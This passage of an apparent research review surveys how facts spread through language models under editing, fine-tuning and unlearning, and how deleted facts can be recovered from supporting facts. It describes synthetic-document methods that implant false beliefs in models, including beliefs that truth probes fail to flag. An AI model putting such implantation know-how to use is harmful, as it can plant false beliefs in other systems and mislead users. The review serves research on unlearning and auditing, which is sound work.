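Their failure cases show that the way a model stores facts doesn't always match how those facts are logically related. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two sentences had very similar gradients, so the edit made "Syria" more likely in both, when it should have become less likely in the negated one. (The paper's abstract associates its failure cases with low similarity, but its negation results show high similarity.) In what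 Qin and colleagues call over-ripple, the model answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edit's gradient was much closer to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and questioned it in the other, GradSim was near zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

Shared storage also connects facts that have no logical relation. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits mainly disturb facts with similar internal representations, and that even the best existing method seriously affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared facts by the cosine between their internal states at a single layer, which takes much less computation than gradients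 do. They tested 1,000 pairs, each with one edited and one unedited fact, on each of three models, using five editing methods. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the disturbance, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

The higher correlations call for some caution because Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. Their layer-by-layer analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. They also found a cluster in GPT-J that contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

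These experiments suggest that an engineer who wants to reset everything K's result changed would miss some beliefs by starting from a list of chemically related compounds. The list would leave out any belief about a dye, a mineral or a composer that happens to share storage with K, and it might include related compounds that the finding never affected.

The unlisted marks probably carry a different risk from the raised probabilities for the relatives, from which someone could re-infer the finding. Nobody can reason from a slightly altered belief about a composer to the stability of K. Such a mark is more like a residual trace of the finding, and it helps only someone who can compare the model with an older copy or a retrained reference.

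### Newer methods and reasoning models

Scores on ripple tests have risen since 2023, but much of the rise may not come from edits spreading to linked facts. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but spoiled 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Edits spoiled more of the facts to be preserved when those facts were packed more tightly together inside the model.

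Their own method plans the edit and its neighbouring facts together. On Llama 3 it scored 72.1% for logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the best earlier method. But every method in that comparison received the neighbouring facts as additional edits, so the scores do not show that one edited fact spread to the others.

Comparing scores between studies is also risky. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 RippleEdits edits to models that generate text by filling in masked words, and to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The benchmark scores only successful edits, so each result covered between 18 and 99 edits. The paper warns against comparing these results directly, and the 2023 scores have the same problem.

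Edited models still handle negation poorly. Liu and colleagues tested nine recent editing methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with four sets of facts. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. In the set containing this example, edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to 96% to 98% of ordinary questions, but they also gave it to 67% to 77% of negated questions, such as what Darrieux's mother tongue was not. The fourth set, Wiki-Counterfact, was an exception, where edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer 93% of the time but was 37% accurate when asked to judge whether the edited statement was true.

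Liu and colleagues conclude that these edits probably create a shortcut from the subject's name to the new object that depends little on the words between them. If so, an edited fact is hardly a belief in the sense that matters for K, because a model that believes K breaks down should also give a low probability to "K is stable", and a shortcut alone would not make it do so.

Other recent benchmarks suggest the same. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates questions from facts that an edit logically implies, and notes that editing methods often fail to keep related information consistent. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) extends the tests to coding and mathematics, using conflicts taken from real-world knowledge.

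There is little direct evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *CRANE* (2026) examined reasoning models that take images as well as text. When an edited fact contradicted the image, the written reasoning rejected the fact, even where the edit had stored it correctly. A reasoning model can therefore hold a fact in its weights and still contradict it in an answer because of other evidence. In a deletion test, a correct-looking answer is even weaker evidence about the weights than it is for a model that answers at once.

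The newer studies by Huang, Liu and both groups led by Baser edited models with at most 8 billion weights. In 2023, ROME's edits spread better in larger models, so edits might also spread better in today's leading systems.

### Recovering the old fact from its neighbours

An edit that propagates incompletely may also leave facts in place that imply the old answer. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used the AlphaEdit method to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3. The edited model answered "Ilvermorny" when asked directly, but it still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 such chains leading from Harry to Hogwarts, 80 remained after the edit.

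To score this, Baser and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the original answers along a chain after the edit, divide the product by its value before the edit, and average the results, giving short chains more weight. If both links in a two-step chain had a probability of 1 before the edit and now have 0.9 and 0.8, the chain scores 0.72. Across 1,406 chains, the average for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 was 0.51. ROME lowered the average to 0.13 but retained less of the surrounding knowledge, with a retention score for other facts of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for AlphaEdit.

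This may be closer to independent rediscovery than to the re-inference it resembles. A reference model trained on the books without the sentence stating where Harry went to school would surely give the same answer, because the link between Gryffindor and Hogwarts doesn't depend on that sentence. The case would match K's relatives only if learning where Harry studied had changed the other links, which the experiment was not designed to test. Asking about each link separately also shows only that a path exists, and a model might not follow the whole path unprompted.

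### From edits to findings

The poor ripple scores give some reason to think that learning K's result would change little else in the model, since edited models and models that learn in the ordinary way store facts in the same kind of network. If a model that is taught that Nicholas is Prince's sibling cannot infer that Prince is Nicholas's sibling, it may also fail to apply K's sunlight result to five other compounds.

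But editing methods are designed to prevent spread. Their usual objective, as Liu and colleagues describe it, rewards the new answer and penalises changes to the model's other outputs. AlphaEdit is stricter and allows only weight changes that have no effect on a stored set of keys. Ordinary training on K's result has no such penalty unless someone adds one, and it can adjust every layer.

Many of the edited facts are also false. An edit that moves Harry Potter to Ilvermorny conflicts with almost everything the model has read about him, whereas a real finding about K would fit with the chemistry behind it. The newly added facts in RippleEdits don't have this problem, but editing still puts them into the weights in an unusual way.

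The scoring in RippleEdits can also miss partial changes, because it checks only whether the model's answer contains the right name. The link between K and its relatives is a matter of degree. If a relative moved from 0.26 to 0.45, the model would still answer "probably stable", and such a test would record no effect. Qin and colleagues avoided this by also measuring changes in log-probability, including the gain for a related fact as a share of the gain for the edited one. The same measurement on K's relatives would show how much of the finding had reached them.

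GradSim may carry over to ordinary learning better than the ripple scores do. ROME calculates its weight change from a formula, while ordinary training moves the weights along gradients, as in the two-weight example. Overlapping gradients should therefore matter at least as much when a model learns a finding from its training data as when the finding is edited in. Researchers can also measure the spread in ordinary training without an editing method limiting it.

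## Training experiments: what one new fact does to related beliefs

Ordinary training has no built-in limit on how far a new fact spreads, so a model that learns K's result from a document might change many more of its beliefs than an edited model would. Several groups have tested this by training models on one new fact and comparing the models' answers before and after.

### Priming in the Outlandish experiments

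Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts, for their paper *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts range from simple true statements to randomly shuffled words. One of the stranger ones, about hurricanes, claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

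They ran a separate training experiment for each text. While a model was going through routine fine-tuning in batches of eight examples, they replaced one example with the text for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Then they gave the model unrelated phrases on the same theme to complete, such as one about the colour of sand. After the vermilion text, a model offered vermilion as the colour of sand, of polluted water and of human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and they score it as

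S = E[P_after(w | c) / P_before(w | c)].

Here w is the keyword, c is an unrelated phrase, and E is the average over all the phrases. Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 for sand and from 0.001 to 0.02 for polluted water. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is 60. The model would still name another colour at least 98% of the time, so the score can be high even when users see little change.

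The researchers looked for a measurement, taken before training, that would predict the score. The best predictor was the probability the model already gave the keyword in that text, ahead of measures such as the text's length and readability. Texts primed the model when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, but hardly did so when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and was clear after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker but still present when a phrase came from a different theme, such as a question about jobs after a text about colours.

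Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. One possible explanation is that a surprising text takes larger weight changes to learn. Consistent with this, priming rose along with memorisation during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but it did not in Gemma or Llama. Overlapping gradients, which GradSim measures, might be part of the mechanism.

The model in the K example assigned a probability of 0.18 to a breakdown, so the result itself was not very surprising. But the threshold applies to words in a text, and a report on K could contain much less predictable words. If the report gave a half-life of 37 minutes, that number would have been hard to predict, and "37" might start to appear in answers about other compounds.

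An earlier and smaller experiment measured how long such a memory lasts. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five absurd paragraphs, including one about mammals arriving from Uranus 79 million years ago, and produced 200 rewordings of each. They mixed these into the fine-tuning data of a PaLM model with 8 billion weights. The model forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off. After as few as 10 presentations, the model could still predict some keywords 10,000 training steps later. The number 79 also appeared in its answers about how fast mammals run.

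Two other versions of each paragraph faded sooner and primed less. One used the same keywords in sensible sentences, and the other shuffled the words at random. This suggests a true and fairly ordinary result would leave a weaker memory than an absurd one. But the test measured recall of particular words, and a linked belief could stay changed after the model has lost the wording.

### Diluting the spread

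In the 2025 study, Sun and colleagues tried two ways of reducing priming. The first, called stepping-stone augmentation, rewrites a text so that it leads up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which makes the word more predictable. They applied this to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 texts in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

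The second method discards the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut the median score by 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The result is odd because methods that thin out weight changes usually keep the largest ones. The earlier study found that discarding the largest 20% of a fact's changes wiped out recall of the fact as well. The two studies used different models and texts, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but stray uses of a word seem to depend on the very largest changes even more than recall of the fact does.

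Both methods work during training, so a laboratory would have to apply them to K's result before knowing that it would want the result removed. The scores also count only stray keywords. A model might stop calling sand vermilion and still hold every belief that properly follows from what it learned.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The Outlandish texts are too strange to show whether a model will reason from a new fact. To test this, researchers mostly use synthetic document finetuning, in which a model trains on thousands of generated documents written as if some fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world, and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of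 these documents, about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time. The most plausible were invented or altered news events, and the least plausible included a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared the results with those from putting the fact in a persuasive prompt and from AlphaEdit, the editing method used to change Harry Potter's school to Ilvermorny. They measured belief depth, which covers how widely a model uses the fact, how well its belief holds up when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally the way it represents real knowledge.

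To test whether models used a false fact, the researchers asked questions that depended on it without mentioning it. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues explain that a model that treats this as true should give a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on the documents and models with the fact in the prompt used most of the facts in such estimates and in practical tasks such as writing code for an oven, but edited models mostly did not. The gravity claim also changed a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

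In one challenge, the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Most beliefs from document training survived, except the most absurd ones, but prompted models often gave theirs up. Extra reasoning made little difference. When the researchers repeated the document training on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and let it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, it switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

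For the internal test, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to find the false facts and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five altered events from before then. The probes therefore could not distinguish sufficiently plausible false facts from the model's ordinary knowledge.

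The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. With the total fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly increased use of the fact in distant reasoning. This matters for K because a result the laboratory discusses in reports, plans and reviews might spread much further than the same row copied many times.

### Which neighbouring beliefs moved

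Slocum and colleagues scored whole answers as fitting one fact or the other. The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* comes closer to measuring a shift like the one in K's relatives, from 0.26 to 0.5, because it used a probe to read off a probability for individual statements before and after document training. The models, Llama 3 versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on 40,000 to 80,000 documents about one of three false facts: bad baking advice, a new dwarf planet, or a claim that the results of sums depend on where you are.

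Each fact had 20 "downstream" statements that it should make more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated controls. One downstream statement for the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives average probabilities before and after training.

| False fact and model | Target | Downstream | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
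| Baking, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Location-dependent sums, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Location-dependent sums, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The target rose in every experiment. With the smaller model, the downstream statements also rose in all three experiments, but so did the changes in unrelated controls need noting, since some of them shifted too. With the larger model, the controls changed little, but the downstream statements rose only for the claim about sums. They fell by 0.06 for the dwarf planet instead of rising.

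Low starting probabilities tended to rise and high ones to fall, with a rank correlation between starting probability and shift of −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negations. Bayes' rule would not produce this pattern. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a probability from 0.01 to 0.08, from 0.25 to 0.75, or from 0.99 to 0.999. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move, and evidence that supports a statement never makes it less likely.

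Some of the movement may occur because the model separates true from false less sharply in general. On simple statements with obvious answers, the 8B model's average gap between true and false ones shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false facts. Training on flight-booking dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause. However, the unrelated controls did not drift systematically towards the middle.

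The probe's outputs are also not quite probabilities. The values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but before training, the 3B model's averages for the dwarf planet add up to 1.20. The same model also gave the invented discovery a probability of 0.94 before training on any text about it. The direction of a large shift in this table is probably meaningful, but a shift of a few hundredths is not.

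### Facts that a model stores but does not use

Training a model on documents does not always give it facts it can reason with. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on made-up facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that it is famous for its lion. When the training texts stated the facts plainly, in ten different wordings, the models answered every simple question correctly. But they got only 35% to 39% right when they had to combine two facts, such as to name the animal Andoria's capital is famous for. They were also about as likely to name Copperton after "the capital of Andoria is not" as after "the capital of Andoria is". Liu and colleagues found the same shortcut between words in edited models.

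A different kind of text worked much better. One such text might say that Copperton is green, that two other cities are red and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is green. The model could not predict this passage only by linking two names that often appear together. After training on these texts, accuracy on the combined questions rose to between 81% and 93%. Document variety may have helped for the same reason in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, since varied documents tend to use a fact as well as state it.

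The gap also appears with true scientific facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues trained six models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on facts from biomedical and academic databases that the models did not already know. One fact was that embryos express the gene IGFBP3, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets that gene. After training, the models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts, such as which drug targets a gene expressed in embryos.

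Dai and colleagues then copied a model's internal representation of the first item in the question from one layer to another and let the model finish its answer. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 12% to 50% on the biomedical facts. Copying adds no new information, so the models already held what they needed, but in a place where their reasoning did not use it. They chose the layers using the correct answers, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could recover.

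*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the same problem in work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where models recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it in later tasks. The models did better when the training documents resembled those tasks. A model trained on K's result might therefore fail to apply it to the relatives. That would leave fewer linked beliefs to reset, but would not make the result itself easier to remove.

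### The same fact in the prompt

A fact is easier to remove from a prompt than from a model's weights. Language models make some use of evidence in the prompt, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update on it more consistently with Bayes' rule. In the Outlandish experiments, the link between how surprising a text was and how much priming it caused was much weaker when the text was in the prompt than when the model was trained on it.

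Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model believe a fact in its prompt as it would believe one learned in training. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it inside a marker. Then they put a new false fact in the marker and counted the answers that relied on it without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000.

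For most types of fact, this model used the new fact in distant estimates and causal questions nearly as often as models trained on documents about that fact alone. It gave up the fact more readily than those models did when a user objected twice and cited reliable sources. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, usually followed the new fact too, but it did so without mentioning the prompt as its source at most one time in five.

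Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the smaller model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many when the prompt contained a false fact. The trained model produced about as few as it did for a true fact. A belief can therefore look genuine inside the network even if the model abandons it under pressure, so an internal reading alone is a poor guide to how firmly a model holds a belief.

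The separation between prompt and weights was also imperfect. At higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, the model asserted false facts even without the marker. For K, keeping the result in a prompt is safer than training on it, but only if nobody later trains the model on conversations that contain the prompt.

### Which changes give the finding away

The experiments mix two kinds of spread. A justified update changes a belief because the finding is evidence about it, as when K's breakdown makes its relatives more suspect. Priming makes the model mention a word or topic more often, whether or not it is relevant, because the model has recently trained on it.

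A laboratory could distinguish priming from inference by training two copies of the model, one on the true result and one on the opposite result in the same words. The probability for each relative should move to 0.5 in the copy told that K breaks down, and to 0.21 in the copy told that K is stable. Both copies are trained on text about K and sunlight, so priming should affect them about equally, and any difference between them should come from the result itself.

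Evidence on stray mentions gives this some support. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on documents alone sometimes brought up the implanted fact in unrelated answers. One had learned a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers also told models that they had recently trained on some information and asked what it was. The models named the implanted fact about equally often whether the question described the information as true or false, so the topic had become prominent regardless of its truth.

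Priming can still help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact, partly because the generated documents used so many words for surprise. Someone with a copy of the original model can find the topic without asking. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after training and averaged the difference in its activations. The average pointed to the implanted topic when decoded into words, and adding more of it to the trained model's activations made the model write text resembling the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text weakened this trace but also affected how far the model accepted the fact.

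Someone who finds such a trace learns that K is worth asking about. They can then infer the answer from the relatives' probabilities, provided that these are still raised and there is a reference to compare them with. An exception is when the primed word is itself part of the result. If "37 minutes" keeps appearing in answers about other compounds, it reveals a detail found only in the record and would count as a residual trace.

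Justified updating makes deletion harder than priming does. A laboratory can dilute priming with unrelated text without losing anything of value, but if it resets the related beliefs, it loses correct predictions.

### From thousands of documents to one result

K's result would enter a training set as one measurement, perhaps with a few notes and reports. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make a model accept a false fact. K would probably need fewer, since most of their facts had to displace something the model had already learned. The Outlandish experiments needed only a few presentations, but they measured words rather than reasoning. These experiments don't establish whether a single true result would shift a linked belief by anything like 0.24.

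Using false facts could bias the estimate in either direction. As with false edits, conflict with what the model already knows should hold back justified updates. Slocum and colleagues found that the model's initial probability for a false fact predicted well how deeply it would take hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures, which suggests that a plausible finding would spread more. But absurd claims produced the strongest priming and the longest memories in experiments by Sun and colleagues, so a plausible finding should leave fewer stray words in unrelated outputs. Dai and colleagues found that models chained even true facts poorly, so we shouldn't assume that truth alone makes a fact spread.

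These results are also hard to extend to today's leading systems, because most of the models tested were far smaller, with 8 billion weights or fewer. In the blog post, the larger model's changes stayed closer to the target, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that belief in the implanted facts stayed level or grew stronger with size, up to 72 billion weights. These findings are compatible, because training may implant a fact more firmly in a larger model while changing fewer beliefs that don't follow from it. If so, a dangerous finding would cause less priming in a larger model, and the justified updates, which spread the finding to related beliefs, would be cleaner.

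## Deletion experiments: inferring the removed fact from what remains

The training experiments followed a new fact outwards into related beliefs. Deletion raises the reverse question of whether someone can work back from those beliefs to the fact. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between editing tests, which change a premise and check its consequences, and deletion, which requires an engineer to find the premises that would let someone reconstruct the deleted fact.

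An ideal reasoner would not leave traces of a deleted result in linked beliefs, because dividing out the result's likelihood also resets those beliefs. Most unlearning methods for language models only train against the unwanted fact, and any change to the beliefs linked to it is a side effect.

### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which some facts imply others with certainty. In its invented example, an engineer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under one of the paper's rules, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. Applying this rule to the two remaining facts recovers the deleted one.

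The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything the rules can derive from them, in any number of steps. Let F be the facts the model held before deletion, R the rules, t the target fact, and U all the facts that the unlearning method removed. The method has deeply unlearned t if

t ∉ Ω(F \ U, R),

where F \ U is what remains after the deletion and Ω is its deductive closure. If the model no longer states t but the closure still contains it, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

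To block the derivation in the example, the engineer must also remove either the fact about the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father. The example therefore has two minimal deep unlearning sets, meaning sets that stop working if any fact is put back. One contains the target and the fact about the marriage, and the other contains the target and the fact about the father.

The number of minimal sets grows quickly with the size of the family. Suppose Wyatt has a sister, Ada, whose mother is Camila. "Wyatt's sister is Ada" and "Ada's mother is Camila" also imply the target, so the engineer now has two derivations to block and can block each by deleting either of two facts, which gives up to four minimal sets. The engineer may also need to prevent the model from inferring the deleted facts. Deleting "Wyatt's father is Xavier" achieves little if the model knows that Ada's father is Xavier,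 because siblings normally have the same father.

Finding the minimal set closest to what a method removed can be computationally infeasible, so Wu and colleagues sample minimal sets instead. Their algorithm removes a random fact from each combination that implies the target, repeats this for every fact it removes, and then restores any fact it didn't need to remove. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

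### The family experiment

The dataset describes 100 invented people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connect the family relationships. Wu and colleagues trained four language models, with between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights, until they had memorised all 700 facts. They then chose 55 family facts and tried to delete each one separately from the fully trained model.

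They compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, increasing the model's error on the unwanted fact.
- Negative preference optimisation lowers the fact's probability relative to the original model, and limits how far the new model can drift.
- The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the fact and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained copy, but it lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours and leaves the weights alone.

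Each deletion has two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever sampled set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still gets right. If the method removed four of the set's five facts, recall is 0.8, but the target may still be recoverable, because the fifth fact can complete a derivation unless the method has damaged something else the derivation needs.

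No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 once recall had reached 0.8. At that point, deleting one family relationship had also removed nearly a quarter of the model's other facts, or about 160 of them. Who's Harry Potter did worst, with an accuracy of 0.21 or less at the same recall.

Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without losing much else, so the difficulty came from the supporting facts. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten others. The methods used no list of these facts and trained only against the target, so they removed the right ones only when the damage happened to spread to them. The damage did spread more to related facts than to unrelated ones. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80%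 of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

The three stronger methods worked better on the Llama models than on the two smaller models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the relations between facts more accurately, which would help a deletion reach the right related facts. But with only four models from three families, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between the models.

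A deletion can also look more or less complete depending on the kind of reasoning a question requires. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions whose answers depend on a deleted fact without stating it. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Louis Joseph was a French citizen should also struggle to name the continent where he held citizenship. The researchers scored forgetting as the percentage drop in accuracy. After a task vector deletion on Llama 3.1, the score was 63.5% for questions that chained two facts but 27.6% for questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

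No single kind of question was always the most revealing. Gradient ascent on the same model scored 88.6% on the backward questions and 33.3% on questions that required eliminating alternatives. Some scores were negative, meaning the model answered better after the deletion. An engineer who tests only one kind of question could choose the wrong method. A correct answer to any of these questions also does not show how it was reached, since the model might have kept a trace of the French citizenship or guessed "Europe" from the name.

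### Links that are only probable

The rules in the family experiment are stricter than real family relationships. Under one rule, if C's mother is A and B's brother is C, then A's child is B, which fails when B and C are half-brothers with different mothers. Scientific evidence is usually looser still. K's breakdown makes a breakdown in each of K's relatives more likely but doesn't imply it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with links of different strengths. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they took 200 real-world facts that the model had learned from a large database built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After each unlearning run, they asked the altered model about facts that might connect the target's subject to its object in up to three steps. The model could answer yes, no or unknown, and they adjusted the probabilities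 of its answers to match how often it was right.

The researchers kept a link if the model answered yes with an uncertainty of at most 1 bit, equivalent to an even split between two answers. A second language model read all the links with their confidence levels and rated from 0 to 5 how easily someone could infer the target. The unlearning score is the relative fall in this rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 scores 0.6.

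One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this fact from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so by a direct test the model had forgotten it. The model was still fairly sure that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Neither fact proves who designed the building, but together they were enough for the rating model to infer the answer.

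In most settings, the unlearning score was at least 20% lower when Wei and colleagues included the supporting links than when they tested the target alone, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of the largest percentage drops are not very informative because the score was already close to zero. In one of the clearer cases, gradient ascent combined with continued training on other facts scored 0.70 on the target alone and 0.53 with the supporting links included, while the model gave the same answers as before to 85% of nearby questions.

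When Wei and colleagues kept only links the model was more confident about, unlearning appeared more successful, so the less certain links must also have been contributing to the inferences. As a check on the ratings, three doctoral students scored the same 50 targets, and their scores correlated strongly with the rating model's. The students sometimes missed routes through 50 to 100 connected facts, and the rating model sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

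The procedure would still miss partial changes in K's relatives, as the scoring in RippleEdits would. A relative that rose from 0.26 to 0.5 would be exactly at the 1-bit limit and only just count as a link, and one that rose only to 0.45 would not count.

### Severing the supporting paths

If supporting facts allow recovery of the removed fact, an engineer can try deleting them too. Wang and colleagues automated this in a method called DUMIC, published in September 2026. It first asks the original model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing in the answers, and so on towards the target's object. It also decodes the model's middle layers into words, which can reveal relevant names the model did not mention.

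A second language model discards any path that does not support the target. The method then chooses a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining path. A fact's weight is the original model's confidence in it, on the assumption that losing a firmly held fact does more damage.

Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. One path to it goes through their father and the other through their mother. In this example, the invented confidences are 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 and 0.6 for the corresponding facts about their mother. The four facts have a total confidence of 3.0. The minimum cut removes only the two facts about Ginny's parents, which total 1.3, and leaves both facts about Ron's in place.

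Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books. They chose the facts with the most supporting paths, which should be especially hard to delete. A path scores 1 if the altered model gets any of the path's facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the path's weakest link has fallen. The table shows the average path score for gradient ascent, the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and accuracy on a general reasoning test.

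| Model and facts removed | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, targets and all supports found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, targets and all supports found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

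Removing every support from Gemma produced a perfect path score by wrecking the model, since a model that gets everything wrong also gets the supporting facts wrong. The minimum cut avoided this and still raised the path score for all five unlearning methods on both models. The cut was also much smaller than the full set of supports. For Qwen, it increased the training set for deletion from 100 examples to 236, while including all the supports increased it to 616.

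Part of the improvement on Qwen came from training on more examples, whatever they contained. When Wang and colleagues expanded the target-only set to 236 examples as well, its path score under gradient ascent rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Selecting the right supports accounted for only the remaining rise, from 0.87 to 0.93. Across the five methods, this selection added between 0.03 and 0.17 to the score, and in each case it left fewer nearby answers unchanged.

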